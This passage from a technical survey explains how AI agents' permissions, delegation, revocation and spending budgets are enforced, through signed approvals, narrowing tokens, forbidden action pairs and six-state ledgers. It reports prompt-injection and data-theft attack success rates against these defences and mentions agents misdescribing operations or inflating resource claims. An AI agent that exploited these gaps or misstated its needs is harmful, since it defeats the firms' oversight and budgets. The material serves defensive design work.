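Yu and colleagues compared SUDP with ten other approaches, and only SUDP received full marks for all four core properties. None of the other ten received full marks for operation binding, which means tying each approval to a single operation. Credential proxies such as Aegis and IronClaw keep the secret from the agent but do not bind approvals in this way. Delegation protocols such as SAGA and HDP can show who authorised an agent, but the agent still holds reusable authority. Because the criteria are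 the researchers' own, the comparison mainly shows that the other systems were built for different purposes. Yu and colleagues scored those systems from public documentation and warn against reading the result as a general security ranking.

SUDP will carry out a harmful operation if the authoriser approves it. The coding agent may propose deleting a table that it wrongly describes as unused, and a tired reviewer may agree. The signature is evidence that the reviewer approved the deletion, but not that they understood it. Asking for approval more often may not help, because people who see many requests start to approve them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue.

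The protocol allows the authoriser to be another agent whose authority ultimately comes from a person, but Yu and colleagues do not specify what would replace the passkey in that case. Agents that divide up work need a way to pass on authority without involving a person at every step.

### Passing on less authority than an agent received

Suppose the research agent starts a subagent to search the web. The subagent should be able to do no more than the research agent can, and preferably much less. This rule is called narrowing, or attenuation in the technical literature.

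Macaroons, a token format that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let an agent restrict its token without contacting the issuer. The issuer signs the token with a secret key. The research agent appends a restriction, such as "search only", and computes a new signature using the old signature as the key. It then gives the subagent the restricted token with only the new signature. The subagent can add further restrictions in the same way, but it would need the old signature to remove the research agent's restriction.

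Prakash (2026) objects in *AIP* that checking a macaroon requires the issuer's secret, so any service that can check one can also forge one. This does little harm if the firm's custodian both issues and checks the tokens, but if the paid API provider has to check them, it could also forge them.

In OAuth token exchange, the research agent sends its token to a central authorisation server and receives another for the subagent, with whatever scope the server allows. Prakash claims that the new token has no record of the original chain. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that the standard has a field called "act", which can be nested to list each party that acted, and another called "may_act", which limits who may act for whom. Muruaga is right about the standard, so Prakash's objection applies only where a server leaves these fields out. But a complete list of parties does not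 ensure that any of them received less authority than the one before, and the standard does not define how much authority each step must remove.

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses a token to record each delegation and narrow the permissions passed on. The token consists of signed blocks, and each agent that delegates work adds another. Each block lists who is delegating to whom and why, which tools the recipient may use, and how much it may spend. Because the signatures use public keys, a service can check the token without being able to forge one.

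| From | To | Tools | Spending ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Coordinating agent | All | $5.00 |
| Coordinating agent | Research agent | Search and browse | $0.50 |
| Research agent | Temporary subagent | Search | $0.10 |

If the subagent adds a block that restores browsing or raises the ceiling to $0.20, the token fails verification. When the subagent finishes, it can add a final block with the result and the cost, $0.03 in this case. By default nobody else confirms that figure.

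AIP rejected all 600 attacks that Prakash tried. He made 100 attempts at each of six kinds of attack, and the attempts within a kind tested the same rule, so the result is closer to six successful checks than to 600. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. They failed against attacks that exceeded the permitted number of delegations or left the reason blank, because ordinary tokens have no rules against either. The rule against blank reasons is easy to satisfy, since any text will do. In a test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP added about 2.4 milliseconds to a run of about 2.7 seconds.

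Unlike a single-use SUDP grant, an AIP token gives its holder, or a thief, reusable authority until it expires.

Narrowing also sets only an upper limit on the permissions an agent can pass on. The research agent can give all of its permissions to a subagent that needs only a search tool, and the chain will still be valid. Zhou and Zhang point out that some systems use a model to choose the scope, while the cryptography only prevents later agents from expanding it.

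The spending ceilings do not limit the combined spending of subagents. A research agent with a ceiling of $0.50 can create ten subagents and give each a ceiling of $0.50. Each token is properly narrowed, but together they allow $5 of spending. Prakash treats each ceiling as a limit on a single token and leaves the software that runs the agents to track the total. One remedy is exclusive ownership of budget shares, so that an agent can no longer spend what it has passed on.

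### Signed permission to pay

Payments use both kinds of permission, for one exact operation and for a range of operations. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records them in signed statements called mandates. An intent mandate, like a standing grant with limits, sets conditions for a purchase that the user will not be present to confirm. The firm might let the research agent buy a market report for less than $100. A cart mandate, like a grant for one operation, covers exact items at an exact price, so the firm would sign it after seeing that the agent had chosen a particular report for $80.

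*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how a payment can go to the wrong account despite a real approval if someone changes the supplier's bank details after a manager approves the invoice. In the paper's protocol, the manager approves a hash of the payer, payee, destination, amount, currency, fees and other terms. Changing any of these produces a different hash, and the payment system accepts only a single-use credential tied to the approved one. The agent's ordinary session credential lets it propose payments but not make them.

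Under ChainIT's protocol, an agent can pay without a person's approval as long as it stays within preset limits. A new payee, a changed destination, a larger amount or an irreversible payment method requires a person to approve the payment. The researchers who describe the protocol are ChainIT executives, and they illustrate it with a scenario rather than a test.

### Harmless permissions that combine into harm

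Suppose the research agent may read confidential customer records and email outside suppliers. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent email the records to a supplier. Narrowing permissions as they are passed down does not prevent this, because a subagent can receive both without exceeding what the research agent had.

Muruaga's system, the Agentic Principal Chain, keeps a history of each session outside the model. It classifies every action by type, such as reading, writing or sending something outside the firm, and checks each new request against a list of forbidden pairs. If the list pairs reading with external sending, an agent that has done one cannot do the other for the rest of the session. The list can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a record, writing it to another file and then sending that file to a colleague.

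When one agent delegates to another, the system computes the new scope as

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

R is the set of permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data, and X the forbidden combinations. The subagent gets only the permissions found in both scopes. It inherits every prohibition in either one, so delegation can add forbidden combinations but never remove them.

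The system also sets six ceilings for a session, which limit the number of delegation steps, the total damage the agents could do (the blast radius), the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, the mixing of domains, and the computing cost. What a parent agent has already used counts toward its subagent's limits. If the session allows two irreversible actions and the coding agent has taken one, its subagent can take only one more.

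Muruaga proves from these rules that the possible damage never grows from one link of the chain to the next. The proof follows a single chain, so it does not by itself cover two subagents with the same parent. If the parent has one irreversible action left, both could inherit it, and the system needs a shared count to stop them both from taking it.

The main theorem is that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome if three assumptions hold: every forbidden outcome requires at least one pair of actions on the list, the list stays fixed during the session, and the system decides on requests one at a time. The proof is short because the system refuses the second action of every listed pair, but the assumptions are difficult to meet.

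Muruaga tested the first assumption by removing one pair from the list. On InjecAgent, a collection of simulated attacks on agents, all 544 attempts at data theft succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with the full list. With one pair missing, 39.9 percent succeeded. Pairs can also be left out by accident, as in a separate test where four deletions got through because nobody had listed reading and deleting as a forbidden pair. The classifier that sorts actions into types also makes errors. In another set of attacks, it labelled two data-export tools as "writing", so 30 percent of the 200 stealthy attacks succeeded.

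The assumption that requests are decided one at a time matters most when several subagents work together. Suppose one asks to read the customer records while another asks to send an email. If the system checks both requests before recording either, it finds no conflict and approves both. To prevent this, it has to record each decision before making the next, so every agent in the session shares one queue.

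The history also ends with the session. In one of Muruaga's own attacks, an agent read data in one session and sent it in another, and the system allowed it. A firm that starts a new session for every task makes this attack easier, unless something outside the sessions records what the agents have read.

Legitimate work sometimes needs a forbidden pair of operations. If the research agent has to email a client a report based on confidential records, the firm can declare an exception before the session starts. An attacker who takes over the agent during that session can use the same exception.

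A list of combinations does not help when a single permitted action is enough to cause harm. On InjecAgent, 60.4 percent of the 510 attacks of this kind still succeeded with the full list. The system also checks whether an action fits the task declared at the start, which helps in some of these cases. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, this check reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6 to 4.0 percent in tests that inserted a harmful call directly into the agent's work.

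Across 949 test cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the restrictions lowered the completion rate for user tasks by 8.6 percentage points when the researcher simulated a person granting the required approvals. The rate fell by 13.9 points when the system refused every action that needed approval.

### Withdrawing permission from part of a chain

Authority is harder to revoke once it has passed through several agents. Suppose the research and coding agents both delegate work to a shared documentation agent, which uses a translation agent. The firm then ends the research project and withdraws the research agent's delegation. The documentation agent still has the coding agent's permission, so it and the translation agent should keep working.

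Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, show that common methods get such cases wrong. A system that cancels everything below the withdrawn link would shut down both shared agents. A system that cancels permissions only within the firm could make the opposite error. If the research agent's link was the only one and the translation agent belongs to another company, it would stop the documentation agent but leave the translation agent's permissions in place.

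VERA represents the delegations as a graph in which each agent is a point and each delegation is an arrow. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that someone can get to by following arrows from a trusted starting point, such as the firm. When the firm withdraws delegation e, the agents that should lose authority are

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

where the backslash means "without". These are the agents for which every path from the firm used the withdrawn delegation. The calculation applies to one permission at a time, so the documentation agent might keep its access to the code and lose its access to the research files.

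If the firm withdraws several delegations together, the system must calculate their combined effect. The documentation agent stays authorised if only the research agent's link or only the coding agent's link is removed, because the other link still authorises it. A system that considers each withdrawal separately therefore leaves the documentation agent's permission in place, even though no path remains once both links are removed. In random graphs that Liu and colleagues generated, separate calculations missed at least one agent that should have lost its permission in about 21 percent of 39,991 cases.

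Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflows and inputs in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, repeating each 20 times. In 320 withdrawals, a shared agent still had another source of authority. VERA kept that agent working every time, while cancelling everything below the link always stopped it. The definitions guarantee this result, so the test mainly confirms that the software follows them. To see how common shared agents might be, they extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 open-source applications. In 31 of the graphs, at least one step had more than one parent, although a step in a workflow is not always a delegation of authority.

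VERA is designed for cases where one valid path is enough, so it does not suit permissions that need several parties to agree. It is also the wrong method for dealing with an agent that has been taken over. If the documentation agent is following planted text, the firm has to withdraw every delegation to it, including the one from the coding agent.

VERA's signed records let a service work out who has lost authority without checking a central registry, but only after it has received notice of the withdrawal. Liu and colleagues leave delivery of that notice to other systems and suggest limiting how many operations can happen in the meantime. They estimate this number as v × (TTL + δ), where v is the rate of operations, TTL is how long a service relies on an earlier check, and δ is how long the notice takes to arrive. If the subagent makes two calls a second, the service rechecks its permission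 every 60 seconds, and the notice takes five seconds, the subagent could make 130 calls after the firm withdraws its permission.

AIP relies mainly on tokens that expire in under an hour rather than on withdrawal notices. If permission is withdrawn when a token has nearly an hour left, an agent making two calls a second could still make about 7,200 more. With the paid API key, those calls would run up an unwanted bill. Even one call with the production key could do harm, so for that key the firm does better to have the custodian check permission at every use. A withdrawal then takes effect once it reaches the custodian, and the firm doesn't have to notify any other service.

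This check cannot stop operations that the custodian has already sent. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) extends VERA's rule to cover them. The system records which delegations support each running agent. If the firm withdraws one, the agent can continue only after switching to another valid source of authority, and the system separately tracks the work the agent sent out under the old one. For example, the coding agent might queue an overnight database change and then lose the research agent's delegation. The coding agent may still have the firm's permission to work, but the queued change depends on the withdrawn delegation, so the firm has to find the change and decide whether to stop it. If the change has already run and the confirmation was lost, Zhou and Zhang's warning about retries applies, because resending the request could run the change twice.

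## How a shared budget is kept from being overspent

Narrowing limits what each agent may do, but not how much the agents spend in total. The research and coding agents can both hold valid grants for the firm's last $50. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats permissions and budgets as separate problems. A grant determines which operations an agent may request, but a budget also needs a rule for who owns the last unit.

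A custodian can keep one running balance for all three agents, but it has to check the balance and subtract from it in a single step. Otherwise it can approve two simultaneous requests for the same $50. Blackburn and colleagues describe the same flaw in payment limits. Before their protocol issues a payment credential, it places a hold, called a reservation, on that amount of the budget so that no other request can be approved for the same money.

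### Dividing the budget among agents

The firm can also divide the budget before the work starts. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, give each agent a contract that sets its budget, its time limit, the tools it may use and what counts as success. An agent that delegates work writes contracts for its subagents, and their budgets may not add up to more than its own:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B,

where B is the parent's budget and each b is one subagent's share. The firm might give $200 to the research agent, $150 to the coding agent and $100 to the review agent, and keep $50 back. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10 to 15 percent for coordination and unexpected costs. When an agent finishes below its share, the rest returns to a pool for the others. The rule closes the gap left by AIP's separate ceiling for each token. It leaves open how large each share should be, which is a matter of allocation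 policy.

Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics. For each topic, a coordinating program passed the work through three agents, a researcher, an analyst and a reporter, which shared 100,000 tokens. (Tokens are the pieces of text by which providers measure and bill model use.) The agents' shares never added up to more than the total. In one trial, however, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. Ye and Tan still report "zero conservation violations" because they count the tokens allocated to agents rather than the tokens spent.

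An agent can overspend the budget because the monitor checks between actions, and the provider reports a call's token count only after the call ends. An agent with 1,000 tokens left can start a call that uses 17,000, and the monitor can only refuse the next call.

Refusing later calls still helps a lot when agents get stuck. Ye and Tan cite an incident from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 API bill. In one of their experiments, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and a second agent reviewed it. Contracts reduced average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The success rate was 52.9 percent with contracts and 60.0 percent without, which was not a statistically significant difference.

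The contracts in that experiment combined a budget of 50,000 tokens with a limit of three rounds instead of six, a cap on model calls, and prompts showing the agents what they had left. The variance that Ye and Tan report is too small for any run under contract to have reached 50,000 tokens. The saving must therefore have come from the other measures, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well a token budget works when agents reach it.

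### Shares that move but cannot be copied

Even a correctly divided budget can be overspent if a program gives the same share to two subagents. If the share is just a number in the program, such as 100, both subagents can read it and each spend $100. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) describes a library for the programming language Rust in which one agent can pass a share to another but no agent can copy it. Each share has an affine type, which means the program can use it at most once. If an agent hands its share to a subagent and the program then tries to use the agent's share again, the program will not compile, which exposes the mistake before any money is spent.

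The compiler prevents a share of the budget from being copied, and the library enforces the spending limit. Before each call, the library estimates the most the call could cost and refuses the call if the share is smaller than that. Otherwise, it subtracts the estimate from the share and returns the unspent part after the call. This also prevents the overshoot in Ye and Tan's test, as long as no call costs more than its estimate.

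Khan compared ways of letting several subagents draw on one budget at once. A careless Python version, in which subagents could read the balance at the same time, overspent in all 30 runs. Three careful versions, including a Python counter that only one subagent can use at a time, never overspent. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same estimates worked as well as the library. The affine type is therefore useful mainly because it shows programmers the mistake immediately, and a firm with careful programmers can get the same protection without it.

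### Sixty-three reported overruns

Khan supports the case for budget controls with a catalogue of 63 overruns that users of agent software reported between 2023 and 2026. Khan searched the issue trackers of 21 open-source projects, each with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. These were the 63 overruns, 28 gaps that the projects' maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases. In the most serious case, a user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending.

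Khan selected projects partly because they had such problems, so, as Khan notes, the catalogue shows that overruns recur in independently developed software but not how common they are. In a further sample of 20 popular projects, chosen without searching for words about cost, 12 had candidate cases. Only one person classified those cases, mostly from a title and first comment.

A second person independently classified the reports in the main catalogue. The two classifiers agreed well on the type of report, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.837 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). But their labels, such as "fixed bug" and "feature request", do not match the split that produces the figure of 63, so the second person never checked that figure directly. Agreement on the cause was only moderate, at 0.44, so the counts by cause, such as 27 cases of repeated retries and 11 of faulty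 delegation, are rough.

### The cost of reserving too much

A reservation has to cover the worst case, which is usually much more than the actual cost. Across 5,190 calls, Khan's default estimate reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average. The median was 2.5 times, so a minority of calls with very large reservations raised the average. An adaptive estimate lowered the median to 2.11 times. Counting the tokens in each request with the provider's own method brought reservations down to roughly the actual cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

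Suppose an API call costs $10 and the custodian reserves $50 for it. The firm gets $40 back when the call ends. Until then, nobody can use that money, so the $500 budget supports ten such calls at once instead of fifty. When the balance falls below $50, the custodian also refuses calls that the firm could afford.

Some models have no reliable maximum cost. According to Khan, providers bill for the hidden text that reasoning models produce before they answer, and the usual limit on output length does not cover it. For these models, Khan recommends using the provider's own reasoning controls as the main limit and the library as a backup.

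Khan's compiler check also works only within one program. If the firm's agents run on different machines, replies can get lost, programs can crash halfway through a payment, and the same message can arrive twice. A ledger that works inside one program can then stop matching what the firm has spent.

### A payment that completes after its refund

Zhu and Wang describe a failure in which agents overspend even though the firm divides its budget correctly and no agent copies a share. Suppose the firm splits $500 equally between the research and coding agents. The coding agent spends its $250. The research agent orders a dataset for $250, but the provider's reply gets lost. After a minute, the program controlling the agents treats the order as failed and returns the $250 to the pool. The coding agent then receives and spends that money too. When the provider completes the original order, the firm's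 spending reaches $750.

Waiting longer before the refund does not solve the problem, because without a reply the program still cannot determine whether the order never reached the provider or the provider filled it but is slow to respond. A refund is safe in the first case but causes overspending in the second.

Services often accept an idempotency key, a unique reference that lets them recognise a repeated request and return the earlier result instead of charging again. This prevents the research agent from buying the dataset twice, but not the late-payment failure, because the coding agent's second purchase is a different operation with its own key. Asking the provider for a refund is also a weaker remedy, since the firm has already exceeded its budget and the provider may refuse or charge a fee.

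### Six states for every dollar

Zhu and Wang's ledger keeps money blocked until there is evidence of what happened to it. Every unit of the budget is in exactly one of six states.

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Available (A) | An agent or custodian owns the money and can spend it |
| In transit (T) | The money is moving between two ledgers and neither side can spend it |
| Reserved (R) | The custodian has set the money aside for an operation but has not released the request |
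| Quarantined (Q) | The request may have reached the service and the outcome is uncertain |
| Committed (C) | A verified receipt shows that the service charged this amount |
| Forfeited (F) | The firm has given up on learning the outcome and will never reuse the money |

The six amounts must always add up to the budget that the firm issued:

A + T + R + Q + C + F = B.

The equation must hold after every step, even right after a program crashes. If the firm also limits something else, such as the number of API calls, the equation must hold separately for that limit, so an agent cannot use leftover dollars to make up for a shortage of calls.

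Tracking who owns each dollar also prevents double counting when one agent receives results from several others. The research and coding agents might each send results to the review agent and report that $100 remains. If both mean the same $100, the review agent would get a total of $200 by adding the figures, when only $100 remains. The ledger combines two shares only after checking that they do not overlap, and it closes the old shares when it creates the new one. Receiving another agent's results does not give the review agent any of that agent's budget.

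A balanced ledger can still be wrong about the outside world. If a service charges $50 and sends a receipt for $0, the ledger returns the whole reservation and the six amounts still add up. Zhu and Wang therefore add a separate condition on real effects, such as payments and changes to a live system. It depends on a gateway, a checkpoint that every request must pass before the service carries it out. Each effect that the gateway records must match exactly one operation in the ledger, no operation may account for two effects, and

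(actual charges of settled operations) + (maximum charges of unresolved operations) ≤ C + Q + F ≤ B.

An operation with an unknown outcome counts against the budget at its maximum possible cost, so the firm stays within its budget even if every such operation went through at that cost.

An earlier system, CapLease, also keeps a durable record of permissions that agents use up. The record survives retries, simultaneous use, delegation and crashes, but CapLease relies on the service to recognise repeated requests. Zhu and Wang consider CapLease the closest to their own system among those that keep such records. Their system adds rules for moving money between ledgers that lose contact with each other and for combining shares from several agents.

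### The $500 budget after a lost reply

Suppose the research agent wants to make a paid API call that costs at most $50, and the firm's full $500 is available.

The custodian first moves $50 from available to reserved. In the same step, it saves a record of the exact operation, the service, the maximum charge and a unique reference. Just before it sends the request, it moves the $50 to quarantine and signs a permit for that operation. The gateway checks the permit and passes the request on. The service carries out the call, but its reply gets lost.

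| Moment | Available | Reserved | Quarantined | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | $500 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| After the reservation | $450 | $50 | $0 | $0 |
| Just before sending | $450 | $0 | $50 | $0 |
| After the reply is lost | $450 | $0 | $50 | $0 |
| After a receipt for $32 | $468 | $0 | $0 | $32 |

A timeout changes none of these amounts. The other agents can spend the remaining $450 while the custodian uses the reference to check the outcome with the gateway. When the custodian obtains a verified receipt for $32, it settles the operation by committing that amount and returning $18, which leaves $468 available. If the same receipt arrives again, the custodian changes nothing because it has already settled the operation.

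The order of the steps matters if the custodian crashes. If it crashes while the money is reserved, its records show that it never released the request, so it can return the $50 without asking anyone. If it crashes just after moving the money to quarantine, the service may never have received the request, but the money stays blocked until the gateway can confirm this. Moving the money only after sending the request would avoid that delay, but a crash between the two steps could then leave the firm with a charge and no record that the request went out.

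The custodian can also recover the money if the gateway proves that the operation never happened and never will. A request that hasn't arrived may only be delayed, so the gateway has to block it permanently before issuing the proof. Zhu and Wang do this with fencing. Each share has a generation number, and once the custodian raises it, the gateway rejects any new request that carries the old number. If the gateway accepted the request before the number changed, the service may still complete it, so the $50 remains in quarantine.

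If neither a receipt nor a proof arrives, the firm can keep waiting or forfeit the $50. Forfeiting is final in this system. If a receipt for $32 arrives a month later, the custodian records it but does not return the other $18. This is strict, but a rule for returning forfeited money would create another way for it to be spent twice, through error or attack.

### Spending while disconnected

Agents that lose contact with one another cannot safely share a budget. Suppose the connection between the research agent's custodian and the coding agent's custodian breaks when $50 remains. Each custodian's latest record shows a balance of $50.

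Zhu and Wang prove that no system can let either side spend the same unassigned money on its own and also guarantee that only one of them does. If only the research agent or only the coding agent wants to spend the money, a system that keeps working while disconnected has to let it. When both want it, each custodian has the same information as it would if its agent were the only one asking, so both approve and the agents spend $100. Choosing at random doesn't help, because both sides might approve.

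Assigning the money beforehand avoids the problem. If the research agent's custodian holds $30 and the coding agent's holds $20 before the connection breaks, each can spend its own share while disconnected, and together they cannot exceed $50. Database designers have long used this method to keep disconnected copies of a database within a common limit, and Zhu and Wang describe it as established work they build on.

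The drawback is that the research agent has to stop once it has spent its $30, even if the coding agent never uses its $20. Transferring the $20 requires a connection. The sending ledger deducts the money from its available balance and marks it as in transit, and a single permanent decision then either completes or cancels the transfer. If the connection fails partway through, neither side can spend the $20 until the connection returns, because a timeout does not count as a cancellation.

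If one custodian holds the API key and adds it to every request, the firm may not need to divide its budget in case agents lose contact with it. An agent that can't reach the custodian can't make paid calls anyway, so one central balance is enough. The firm needs to assign shares beforehand if it runs several custodians, perhaps in different regions, and wants each to keep working when the others are unreachable. Even with a single custodian, the firm still needs quarantine, because the provider's reply may be lost.

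### What the model checking and crash tests covered

Zhu and Wang prove their main results by hand and support them with two kinds of test. One is model checking, in which a program explores every state that a simplified version of a system can reach and checks whether any of them breaks the rules. Their model of settlement had two units of budget and two agents, and included timeouts, crashes, late effects and forfeiture. The checker reached 16,592 distinct states without finding a violation. A second version, written in JavaScript, reached the same number. When the researchers changed the rules so that a timeout returned the money, both versions quickly exposed the late-payment failure.

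These models could not test everything the ledger equation requires, because they give each unit exactly one location and so could never show a unit with two owners. A separate model of dividing and combining shares could show this, but it had only 21 distinct states. When the researchers let that model combine outdated records without checking for overlap, it counted eight units where only four existed. They had removed two checks at once, so the result does not show what either contributes by itself. The claim that no dollar ever has two owners therefore depends mainly on the written proof.

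For the crash tests, Zhu and Wang built a working ledger and gateway as two separate programs, each with its own database. Across ten scenarios, they forcibly stopped a program nine times, for example just before or just after it saved a reservation, accepted a request or recorded a receipt. They also tested repeated receipts, requests with an old generation number and a late completion. A separate program checked the saved records and found no violations in any scenario, but it did catch the overspending in a version that refunded money after a timeout.

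Typical requests in these tests took about 10 to 12 milliseconds on one machine, though Zhu and Wang warn against treating this as a measure of performance. The tests used scripted events instead of a language model and no paid provider, and the working version did not transfer money between separate ledgers or combine shares. The tests therefore give reasonable support for the handling of lost replies and crashes, while support for the more complicated parts of the design, including transfers between disconnected custodians, comes from the proofs and the small models.

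### What the gateway has to guarantee

The limit on real spending holds only if the gateway and the service behind it meet several conditions. Every paid request must pass through the gateway, so the limit fails if an agent has its own copy of the API key. The gateway must recognise a repeated request even if it arrives by another route or in another format. It must also reject requests from old generations, keep a record that the custodian can query, and never give conflicting reports of the same operation.

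The service's cooperation matters most after a lost reply. Zhu and Wang distinguish services by the evidence they provide. If the custodian can query the service about past requests and have it block old ones, it can usually find out what happened. If the service only sends receipts, a lost receipt may leave the $50 in quarantine permanently. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the ledger can stay internally consistent but cannot show what the service charged. Adding a gateway in front of an uncooperative service does not supply the missing evidence, because the gateway can record what it sent but not what the service did with it.

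Guaranteeing a budget also requires an enforceable maximum charge for each call. If the paid API can charge $70 for a call on which the custodian reserved $50, no accounting by the firm can guarantee that it stays within budget. The firm can reserve more, split a long call into smaller parts with a reservation for each, or accept that it is monitoring its spending without a hard limit. Khan's difficulty with hidden reasoning text is an example of this problem. Taxes, exchange rates and later corrections to a bill can also push the final cost above the recorded charge unless the firm's rules account for them.

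A compromised agent can still use up its own share on worthless calls. It can also start many operations without finishing them, which blocks money that other agents might need. Zhu and Wang recommend limiting how much each agent can reserve and having a human review large amounts that stay in quarantine for a long time.

The equation also covers only one grant at a time. If someone at the firm mistakenly issues two $500 budgets against the same $500 in the bank, both ledgers will balance while the agents spend a total of $1,000. To prevent this, the firm has to apply the same accounting to the bank balance, treating it as the budget from which it issues every grant.

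## How a custodian decides which agent gets what

A ledger can keep the three agents from spending more than $500 between them, but it doesn't determine how they split the money. The research agent could get all $500 without breaking the limit. When the agents request more than $500 in total, the custodian also needs an allocation rule.

Suppose the provider of the paid API allows the firm 100 calls a day. The review agent needs 20 calls, the coding agent 50 and the research agent 60, for a total of 130.

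### Four ways to divide 100 calls

The simplest rule is first come, first served. If the research agent asks first and takes 60 calls, and the coding agent then takes the remaining 40, the review agent gets none. This could happen often, because the review agent can't start until there is code to review.

Fixed quotas protect agents that ask late. If each of the three agents gets 33 calls, the review agent has all it needs but leaves 13 unused, while the other two run short.

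Under proportional sharing, the custodian divides the calls in proportion to the claims, so the agents get about 15, 38 and 46. The coding agent can gain by exaggerating. If it claims 100 calls instead of 50, the claims add up to 180 and its share rises to about 56, which is more than it needs. The review agent drops to 11 and the research agent to 33. The others can respond by inflating their own claims, and then the custodian can no longer learn much about anyone's needs from the claims.

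Max-min fairness makes the smallest share as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. The custodian can do this by handing out one call at a time in rotation and skipping any agent that already has what it asked for. After 20 rounds, each agent has 20 calls, which is all the review agent asked for. The other two split the remaining 40 calls, getting 20 more each for a total of 40 each.

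| Rule | Review (needs 20) | Coding (needs 50) | Research (needs 60) | Coding, if it claims 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served (research, coding, review) | 0 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Equal quotas | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Proportional to claims | 15 | 38 | 46 | 56 |
| Max-min fairness | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

### Why exaggeration gains nothing under max-min fairness

The max-min rule gives each agent

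share = min(claim, λ),

where λ is a common ceiling that makes the shares add up to 100. Here 20 + λ + λ = 100, so λ is 40. The coding agent already gets the ceiling when it claims 50, so claiming 100 changes neither the ceiling nor its share. Claiming less than 40 would only reduce its share. The review agent gets all it wants and has no reason to lie.

Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, proved that this is the only rule that is efficient, anonymous and strategy-proof. Efficient here means that no agent gets more than it wants while others get less than they want. Anonymous means that the result depends on the claims and not on who makes them. Strategy-proof means that no agent can do better by misreporting what it wants, whatever the others do. First come, first served isn't anonymous because an agent's place in the queue matters. Equal quotas aren't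 efficient because they waste calls, and proportional sharing isn't strategy-proof because it rewards exaggeration.

The proof covers a single resource that the custodian can divide as finely as it likes. It also assumes that each agent has an ideal amount and is worse off the further its share is from it. This assumption fits a research agent that can always use one more search, but not a coding agent whose job is worthless unless it gets all 50 calls. Giving that agent 40 would waste them. The rule also counts each agent once, so someone could claim several shares by using several identities. *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* avoids this by setting quotas for the party behind the agents rather than for each agent.

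It is unclear how often language models would exaggerate their needs in practice. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) found no over-claiming by frontier models on short tasks whose results could be checked from outside, but a custodian usually can't check whether a research project needs 60 searches. Planted text could also lead an honest agent to inflate its claim.

### Sharing several resources

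Agents often need more than one resource at once. Suppose the research and coding agents share 100 API calls and 100 minutes on a rented server. Each research task takes four calls and one minute, and each coding task takes one call and four minutes. If each agent gets half of each resource, each can finish only 12 tasks, because the research agent runs out of calls and the coding agent runs out of minutes.

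*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extended max-min fairness to such cases. An agent's dominant resource is the one it uses the largest fraction of, and the rule equalizes those fractions as far as the agents' needs allow. The research agent would get 80 calls and 20 minutes, and the coding agent 20 calls and 80 minutes, so each could finish 20 tasks. The paper proved that no agent gains by misstating what its tasks require if it needs the resources in fixed proportions.

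This protection can reduce the total work done. *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (2026) gives an example with two agents and a rule that seeks the most total work within a fairness limit. With honest reports, one agent completes 57 percent of what it could do with all the resources, and the other completes 71 percent. If the worse-off agent overstates its need for one resource, both end up at 62.5 percent. Dominant resource fairness would give both agents 62.5 percent with honest reports, and neither could gain by lying, but their combined total would be about 3 percent lower than under the first rule with honest reports.

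### Giving priority to valuable work

Max-min fairness does not depend on what the calls are for, so ten calls to fix a security flaw count the same as ten calls to collect background reading. The firm can correct for this by giving agents weights, so that an agent's ceiling is its weight times λ. If the coding agent has a weight of two and the others have a weight of one, the review agent gets 20 calls, the coding agent gets 50 and the research agent gets 30. The firm chooses the weights, so the coding agent cannot raise its own weight by asking.

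A custodian could also give each call to the agent whose work would benefit most. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) calculates such a division for 12,000 tokens of model output and five agents working in sequence. It gives more tokens to agents whose reliability improves slowly, since the others become reliable with fewer. The calculated reliability is higher than with equal or proportional shares. But the calculation assumes that each agent's rate of improvement is known. If the custodian has to ask the agents how valuable their work is, they can exaggerate that as easily as the number of calls they need.

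Priority can also cost more than it is worth, even when the values are accurate. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* describes a test that sent high-value tasks to a more expensive model. On scheduling tasks, success rose from 60 to 100 percent, but the cost of the whole set of tasks rose 4.8 times. The paper concludes that the extra reliability wasn't worth the money on those tasks.

### When a bid says something about value

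Auctions are meant to get bidders to report their values honestly by making them pay for what they win. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the last block of ten calls is worth $8 to the coding agent's work and $5 to the research agent's. If both bid honestly, the coding agent wins and pays $5. Bidding $10 would not improve this result, and if the research agent bid $9, the coding agent would pay $9 for calls worth $8.

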